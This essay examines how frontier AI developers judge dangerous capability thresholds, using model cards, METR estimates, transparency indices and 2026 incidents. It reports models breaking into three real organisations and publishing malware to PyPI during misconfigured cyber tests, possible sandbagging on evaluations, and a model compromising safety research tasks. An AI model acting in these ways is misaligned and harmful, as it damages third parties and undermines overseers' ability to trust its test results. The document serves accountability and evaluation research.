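Developers can rule out a danger with an easy test of something an attacker would certainly need, such as basic knowledge of how to grow a virus. A model that fails the test probably can't help with the rest of the attack. To show that a model does have a dangerous ability, developers can use a hard test so close to the dangerous act that success is nearly proof, as when Astra broke out of a real browser.

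| | The model fails | The model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | Rules the danger out, if the testers got the model's best effort | Leaves the question open |
| Hard test | Leaves the question open | Rules the danger in |

Once models pass all the easy tests, a developer can't use those tests to rule anything out. If the model hasn't passed a hard test, or no acceptable hard test exists, the developer has to rely on judgement. This is now the usual position in biology, where testers can't responsibly carry out the real act. In cybersecurity, a team can let a model attack a real browser on the team's own computers, which is probably one reason OpenAI could give concrete evidence for its decision.

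When results are inconclusive, a developer has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave people the level of help with weapons that required them. If Anthropic had instead required evidence that the model had reached that level, it could have released the same model with weaker protection on the same results.

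A developer can also rule out a danger by comparing a model with an earlier one. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't reached its threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of that ability. This is a good argument if Anthropic was right that Mythos 5 hadn't reached the threshold either. A company can't use it for its strongest model, which is the one that matters most.

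By November 2025, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, according to the Claude Opus 4.5 card. Hjalmar Wijk pointed this out in a thread that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong. Heavy users on Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them twice as productive (median) or more than three times as productive (mean). Wijk suspected that these estimates were inflated, but he thought the card contained very little evidence against a dramatic speed-up in the near future.

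### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use previously developed weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

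The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR writes that a model reaches this threshold when a well-resourced team can use it to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. A model could therefore be very useful to experts without reaching CB-2.

The CB-1 verdict is easier to follow. Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, because it gave specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Later models were generally more capable, so there was little reason to lower the classification. Reversing it would take strong evidence that novices gain almost nothing from the model. The laboratory trial couldn't provide that, because its results were compatible with a doubling of the novices' success rate and it tested much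 older models, from mid-2025.

The CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5 depends on a series of comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biological and chemical evaluations. It had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold after automated tests and exercises with people. Anthropic had reached the same verdict on the earlier Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, judging Opus 5.5 by its similarity to Mythos 5.1 would repeat the mistake.

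The evidence that these models fell short concerns scientific judgement more than knowledge. According to *Overview*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, that model was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at deciding which hypotheses were worth pursuing. The same weakness appeared in the expert exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's card for that model as saying that no report "to date" had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which includes reports from earlier models. Graders credited Opus 5.5 with saving 8.4 working days, but a model can save experts time and still leave them with a plan that wouldn't work.

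Automated tests add less. MCNAIR says that, as far as it knows, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since an RNA design task in the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. MCNAIR's assessment of the public evidence highlights the dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. These evaluations are more relevant to the threshold than an automated score, but slower to run.

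The definition of CB-2 also changed during 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance. Even so, evidence that a model gives significant help to a capable team sounds close to the earlier description but falls well short of the newer one.

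The CB-2 verdict has no published numerical cutoff, a gap that Mowshowitz also found in the Mythos 5.2 card. The definition suggests that the verdict for Opus 5.5 should have changed if teams without the rare specialists had used the model to produce new designs that independent experts considered feasible, because the main argument for "not crossed" would then have failed. A small rise in the RNA design score probably shouldn't have changed the verdict, because that task is only one part of the work.

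A CB-1 verdict affects which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, for example, and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. The effect of a CB-2 verdict is less clear. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protections for both levels with Mythos 5, although it had judged that the model met only CB-1. If so, a mistaken verdict on CB-2 would have done less harm, because protections for that level were already in place.

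### The dispute over AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two parts. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model wasn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that it didn't cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which the company sets at a factor of two. The danger is that AI systems could improve so quickly that safety work and everyone outside the company would fall behind.

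In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that the company didn't believe its own use of the model was doubling the overall pace of its AI research. A few days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

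METR's main measurement used the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score:

speed-up = growth in AECI per month since October 2025 ÷ growth per month before then

A value of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The answer varies with the models and methods included:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
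| Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate using all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The dispute is mainly about whether the numbers mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The measurement itself is largely undisputed, since Anthropic's own estimate in the Mythos 5.2 card almost equals METR's. Mowshowitz also reports that when Anthropic refitted its model of the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

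METR's estimate covers the company's progress across a series of models, some of them unreleased, rather than Mythos 5.2 alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz says the highest estimate depends on Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. Help Net Security reports that during training Anthropic also kept some of Mythos 5.2's AI research abilities, such as improving language model architectures, near the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's progress could therefore be speeding up dramatically without Mythos 5.2 being the cause.

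Anthropic can also argue that AI isn't responsible for all of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below the threshold. At the upper end of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4 times.

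The estimate itself may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models could mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's ability, and that part of the apparent acceleration was the scores catching up. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

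One objection to Anthropic's verdict is that it is too confident, because an estimate of 1.88 with an interval that extends to 2.28 doesn't show that the true figure is below 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR also had evidence that the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

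Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold of two.

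Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's findings on the day they appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a further report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

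Mowshowitz reports that the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, to state that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the specified acceleration. The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

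The statements in the card and the S-1 can both be true, but someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. The available numbers suggest that the speed-up so far is probably a little below two and possibly above it, which is too uncertain to support a firm "no". Anthropic was also less cautious here than it had been with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it treated its inability to rule out a danger as enough reason to act.

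### How staff productivity becomes research progress

Before the index showed a clear change in the trend, Anthropic relied more on the argument that, although AI made its staff more productive, a large gain in productivity produces only a small gain in overall progress. This could be right, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and share limited computing power. But it is hard to decide how much productivity must rise to double progress.

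Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges Anthropic's answer. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or a factor of about 40 if staff were four times as productive. Redwood's author guessed that a factor of about five would be enough, if that factor measures how much faster people get through their work. A fourfold gain therefore looks reassuring under Anthropic's estimate but alarming under Redwood's, and neither side has a direct measurement.

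The productivity figures are uncertain too. In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate them from the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. One standard economic formula raises the increase in output to the power of the share of time:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

METR warned that new code may not be equivalent to old code, for instance because AI systems write longer code. If so, the increase in useful output and the uplift are both less than eightfold. Staff surveys have produced much higher numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the answers very weak evidence.

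METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it alone. Anthropic's later cards include an estimate of the speed-up, which makes that possibility much harder to overlook.

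In April, Anthropic gave a different reason for discounting the Mythos Preview results, which also showed faster progress. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*, it credited the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic described the improvement as a one-time jump at the time, but by the Mythos 5.2 card it had concluded that a lasting increase in the rate of progress fitted the scores better.

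### OpenAI's threshold decisions for GPT-6.2

OpenAI made the opposite decision about AI research in the same month. It determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not, according to passages thezvi quoted from the GPT-6.2 card.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own threshold, and the two thresholds apply to different things, so these decisions don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at AI research than Mythos 5.2. OpenAI classifies the abilities of a particular model, so it could classify two models in one release differently. The second part of Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the whole company, and it is hard to attribute that speedup to any single model.

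The consequences also differed. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models and improved its internal security against misuse and misaligned behaviour. It could still release Astra after admitting that the model had reached High, so the admission harmed the company less than a ban would have. Thezvi didn't expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if they were ever needed.

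OpenAI rates both models High in biology. The card reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for Critical. OpenAI had good reason to keep the High classification, because earlier models had already shown the ability and a small drop on the easier tests doesn't mean it is gone. Thezvi doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating but wasn't sure. Low scores are weaker evidence against that rating because the models may have been sandbagging.

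### Stating in advance what would change the conclusion

STREAM, the reporting standard for benchmarks, asks developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusions. A stricter version would ask them to publish those conditions before testing. For example, a developer might write that it will treat a model as having CB-2 capabilities if two teams without specialists produce plans that independent experts rate at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility.

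The main benefit is that a developer under pressure to release would find it harder to explain away a bad result. This matters most when each model is only a little better than the last, because the condition stays fixed as successive models get closer to meeting it. Outsiders could also see whether a verdict of "not crossed" was a close call.

According to Samadi, OpenAI registered its persuasion thresholds before it tested GPT-4o in 2024. The model's voice results were low risk, while its text results "marginally" crossed into medium. Because the thresholds were already set, OpenAI couldn't dismiss the small margin after seeing the text results. But Samadi also points out that the single label "Medium" was simpler than the mixed evidence behind it.

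The first argument for relying on expert judgement is that no one knows much about where the thresholds should be. According to Samadi, Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision is likewise a judgement based on all the evidence, including how good the tests were. A cut-off chosen too early can be useless. In the Claude 4 planning trial, the cut-off was a fivefold uplift, which perhaps no model could have reached.

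Experts can also use evidence that nobody anticipated. A model might stay below every published cut-off and still do something alarming in an unscripted exercise, or it might pass because the test was faulty. A fixed cut-off also gives a developer a reason to keep its model just below it. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened Mythos 5.2's research abilities partly to stay under a factor of two. Any such weakening may have made the model safer, but it could also mean that the threshold no longer gives warning about the stronger models a company keeps for itself.

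In the AI research dispute, Anthropic had a threshold of two and an estimate of 1.88, but people still disagreed about which models to include, how much of the speed-up to credit to AI, and whether expected progress counted. A useful condition would have to specify those choices as well as a number. It would also have to assign the burden of proof, for example by treating the threshold as crossed whenever the 95% interval includes two. Anthropic's estimate would have crossed the threshold under that rule.

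A reasonable compromise is for the developer to treat a threshold as crossed when a result meets the published condition, unless it publishes specific reasons for deciding otherwise. Experts could still declare a threshold crossed when no condition had been met, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. Gentic.news suggests adding intermediate warning levels, which would let a developer strengthen its safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. Mowshowitz, who has pressed Anthropic for trigger points in biology and cybersecurity, admits he doesn't know how to find the right ones.

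## Finding what evaluation results leave undocumented

Even a well-argued verdict on risk leaves out much of what people need to know about a model. A test result shows how the model behaved under set conditions, but not what the developer trained it on, whom it suits, what it cost to build or what people use it for. Mitchell and colleagues asked for several of these facts in 2019. Anthropic partly acknowledges this gap in its February 2026 risk report, which describes its system cards as analysing only some dimensions of risk.

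### Whether origins matter if the results are good

A developer could reply that test results matter more to safety than where the training data came from. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous whatever texts it learned from, and a complete list of those texts wouldn't make anyone safer if the model lacked that ability. Developers test for dangerous abilities partly because they can't reliably predict them from the training data. The reply is right for decisions about capability thresholds, and someone who had to choose between the test results and the data list for such a decision should take the results.

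Readers need to know something about the training data to interpret evaluation results. A high score means less if the model saw the questions in training, and good results on conduct tests mean less if the developer trained the model on similar situations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

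Evaluation results don't cover harms that have nothing to do with the model's answers. A model could pass every safety test even if its developer underpaid the people who labelled the data, or used a great deal of electricity and water. Only the developer and its suppliers can document these things.

Testing can partly show whom a model suits. For example, a developer can measure whether a model works equally well for speakers of different languages. If a model card has no such result, the developer either didn't run the test or didn't report it.

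### What 186 release reports covered

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much developers report about seven subjects of this kind. The study is separate from the Evaluation Cards project, though Reuel led both. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The researchers gave each report a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

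- 0: the report has nothing on the subject.
- 1: it has a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: it has a concrete result but little about the method.
- 3: it has enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to give credit for details of hardware and resource use.

The averages below come from the study's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models in each quarter. They are split after the third quarter of 2023 because the study found that environmental reporting decreased significantly after that.

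| Subject | All 186 reports | To September 2023 (54) | From October 2023 (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

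No subject averaged as high as 1 across all the reports. Only 15 reports, or about 8%, included anything on the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. Environmental reporting fell by more than half.

Bias reporting also fell, but not steadily. The average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. That quarter had only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the rebound. The mix of developers also changed over the years, which could produce a fall even if no company had become less open. However, Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early OPT and Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release.

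Outside sources scored far higher on average than developers' reports, at 2.64 against 0.77. The release reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes developers' later publications. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers found outside sources by searching for work on each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A published paper about bias will naturally cover bias in more detail than a general report on a new model.

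The scores also don't measure how well a card covers severe risks. The study excluded evaluations of subjects such as biosecurity, and it assessed whether developers had reported something, not whether their tests were sound. Anthropic averaged 0 on environmental costs and 0.51 overall, yet its cards have some of the longest chapters on dangerous abilities.

### What developers said about the gaps

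The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One, from a for-profit company, said bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they help sell a product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that don't want to look bad report nothing.

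Some gaps have more innocent causes. One interviewee said that most of the seven subjects lack meaningful tests and that designing new ones takes a long time. Another pointed out that some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes it harder for even a willing developer to estimate its environmental impact.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these motives is. But difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the fall in environmental reporting, because several companies used to publish the information. Meta still had the highest environmental average of the major developers, at 2.75.

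### How much transparency fell in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of facts, from data sources to government contracts. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model and its practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but much of that fall is due to changes in the index.

First, the set of companies changed. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition also had scores in 2024. The other four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored below the nine companies' average. The published averages imply that the nine averaged about 49 in 2025. That is still below the 2024 average of 58, but leaving out the other four removes roughly half of the gap. The correction is imperfect because the 2024 average included companies that later dropped out.

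Second, fewer companies submitted reports for the index, down from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The 2024 reports made public an average of 16.6 previously private items per company. For the other six companies in 2025, including Anthropic and Mistral, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves. The lack of reports might explain some of Mistral's 37-point drop and Anthropic's 5-point drop. It can't explain the drops at Meta (29 points), OpenAI (14), Google (6) and Amazon (2), which submitted reports in both years.

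Third, only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were reworked. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model to improve. Stanford HAI, the university institute that summarised the results, also asks readers to keep the new criteria in mind. Even a fall as large as Meta's, from 60 to 31, therefore doesn't mean that the company withdrew half of what it used to publish.

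Some companies became less open by any standard. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but not in 2025. Apart from such cases, the index is better evidence that transparency was low in 2025 than of how far it had fallen.

In the 2025 scores, companies averaged 9.2 points out of 34 for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less. The average for disclosing information about the model itself, including its evaluations, was 13.8 out of 30. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, so a company can disclose nearly all of this, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer.

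### When the tested model differs from the one in use

A card records one version of a model, but customers may be using another, and the difference can begin before release. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company tested the final version, but some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to judge what the model might be able to do, but it doesn't describe the model that customers get.

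After release, the developer can retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or replace a classifier. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a "silent update" as a change the developer doesn't publicly disclose that materially affects how the system behaves towards users. They scored nine developers on what outsiders can find out about such changes, using public documents and ordinary access to each developer's API, the connection through which other software uses a model. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored 23, Anthropic 20 and Meta 8.

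| What outsiders can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions in the API | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A list showing which exact version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version that the developer tested, named in the safety document | 1 (partly) |
| A way to confirm that an answer from the API came from the tested version | 0 |

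Most of the developers published serious safety results but didn't link them to the product. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested, so customers can't tell whether the safety results apply to the one they are using. Anthropic, the partial exception in the table, names the exact version, but customers have to trust the company that the API is serving it.

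Developers can change a model substantially without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. It recorded the changes in its release notes, but a company that had built software on "deepseek-chat" and read only the first report would have been relying on old evidence. Chatbot users know even less, since none of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version it ran.

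Safeguards can also depend on which company sells access to the model. Microsoft's Azure service turns on content filters by default for GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have those filters. The results of a safeguard test on one service may therefore not hold for the other.

A zero in the table means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check whether a developer secretly swaps its models, not that the developer does so. One person did the scoring, although a co-author later audited the evidence. Some undisclosed changes probably make a model safer, for example by closing a jailbreak before attackers learn of it.

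The hosting company Replicate already solves part of the problem by labelling each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents and keeping old versions available. A tester who records the code can later confirm that the model has not changed. When a model does change, Abraham and Bucknall propose that the developer's duty should depend on the kind of change. A large shift in ability or in refusals would require new tests, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a new classifier or set of instructions would require an entry in a public log. They leave open how large a shift should count, and they warn that developers might keep behaviour steady only on the questions used to measure it.

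### Use inside the company before a card exists

A developer's staff usually start using a model before the public can read anything about it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

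Before a model's release, staff may have versions without the public safeguards, and the model may work on the company's code, its security systems or the training of its successor. A misaligned model could do serious damage through this work without ever reaching a customer. A model card published on release day comes too late for outsiders to assess this period of internal use.

Some models may never get a card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model and didn't plan to release it. Outsiders learned about Model 2 from the company's August risk report, which covered events only up to July 15. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with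 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anyone who judged the company's abilities by its public models alone would have underestimated them.

Laws have begun to address internal use, but they largely let developers decide what to report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose or make public.

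They propose a list of questions about the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Some would produce answers that no benchmark could give:

- How long do models usually work without a person steering them: seconds, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?
- Has the company tried to get the model to fool its monitors?

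Developers already volunteer a little of this information. For example, OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Fuller disclosure could reveal research plans to competitors or push them to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues recommend keeping most information about protection against malicious insiders confidential, because those insiders could use it. Both suggestions are sensible, but they leave the public dependent on what regulators notice and choose to pursue.

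### What the incidents of 2026 added

In the summer of 2026, important evidence about Claude's conduct came from tests that had gone wrong. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's July 30 disclosure that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Mythos 5 also created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems after it reached PyPI, a public library of Python code.

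Anthropic designed these exercises to measure hacking ability. In its account of the incidents, Anthropic explains that most of its cyber test environments have no internet connection and that it tells the model so. Outside partners create some of the tests and help run them. A hacking score depends on the model attacking the right target, and the designers had assumed that it couldn't reach any others. The incidents showed what the models did when that assumption was false, and that Anthropic had less control over its own tests than a reader of its model cards would have supposed.

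Unlike a planned test, the incidents don't give a rate, because nobody set the conditions or counted how often a model could have attacked a real system but didn't. How worrying an incident is also depends on what the model believed. A model that has been told it is offline may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. That is less worrying than knowingly attacking a stranger, though the damage to the company is the same.

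The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second kind of incident, involving safeguards. A route into Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. Red-team results on how well a classifier resists attack can't show whether it is running on every route into the model.

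The incidents in the cyber evaluations affected Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. On July 24, in its card for Claude Opus 5, it still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, in its August risk report, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to low and, according to Axios, cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

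The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, and quotes its statement that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The new rating doesn't mean that Anthropic had measured an increase in danger. Raising it was reasonable because the case for "very low" depended partly on Anthropic knowing how its models behaved and being able to contain them. The incidents weakened both parts of that case without changing any benchmark scores.

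## Checking a card against outside evidence

A developer chooses the tests in its model card, runs most of them and decides how to describe the results. Readers who don't want to take all of this on trust can look for outside evidence, and it saves effort to ask about it in this order:

1. Can an outsider rerun the result?
2. Has anyone else tested the same model?
3. What access did they have, and for how long?
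4. Who chose them, and who paid them?
5. Could they publish whatever they found?

It hardly matters who paid for an outside check if any competent person can reproduce the result. But when only one outside team could run the test, readers have to rely on that team, and how much they should trust it depends on its access, funding and freedom to publish.

### Simula's review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

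Rerunning a benchmark requires the questions, the test settings and the model, and cards rarely supply all three. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises an attempt to judge one card by this standard. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how open and verifiable the documents were, not how safe the models were. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the models when Simula published the summary, because Anthropic had shut them down for everyone after a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

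The reviewers concluded that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, some on a large computing budget, and some on configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. A government institute could pay for the computing, but it couldn't buy access to those configurations. The scores may still be correct, and the reviewers found similar practices across the industry.

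Their sharpest criticism concerns regressions, meaning respects in which the new model was worse than earlier ones. They list three:

- In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks.
- The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection.
- The model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

Anthropic reported all three, but Simula says it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. The reviewers call this the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better than the evidence shows.

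The card's summary partly supports this complaint. Anthropic first wrote that the models generally perform "similarly to our previous models" on prompts about its usage policy and users' wellbeing. It then immediately acknowledged regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. The complaint about self-harm is therefore about emphasis, because anyone who read the whole paragraph would have learned of the problem. Anthropic added that it had largely dealt with these issues by changing the standing instructions in its own chat app. Those instructions don't apply to products that other companies build on the model, so those companies should treat the regression as unresolved.

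The sevenfold increase sounds worse, but the summary doesn't include the underlying rates. Readers need those rates from the card to judge how much the increase matters.

Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for the information its card gave about contamination and about how the model compared with others. The reviewers also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards had included. Reaching both findings required comparing the card with rivals' cards and with Anthropic's earlier ones.

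The review also objects to a background safeguard that made the model do worse on some advanced tasks without notifying users. This appears to be a safeguard on AI development that Anthropic has since revised. The card's changelog for June 11, two days after publication, describes a new version that passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about how the earlier version affected the model's alignment. Checking which edition of a card a critic read helps readers judge whether the criticism still applies.

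### Finding another test of the same model

The public learned of AISI's finding about safety research partly because Anthropic published it. A developer deserves credit for including an unfavourable outside result, but it also chooses which outside results to include and how to summarise them. The tester's own publication, if there is one, is a better source than the developer's summary.

Competitors sometimes provide outside evidence by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. Anthropic saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models generally respected the order of priority among instructions but did less well on jailbreak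 tests. Praise for a rival's product is fairly credible because it runs against the tester's commercial interest. But both companies switched off some external safeguards for the tests, so the results apply more to the models than to the products. Both had also released newer models by the time the results appeared.

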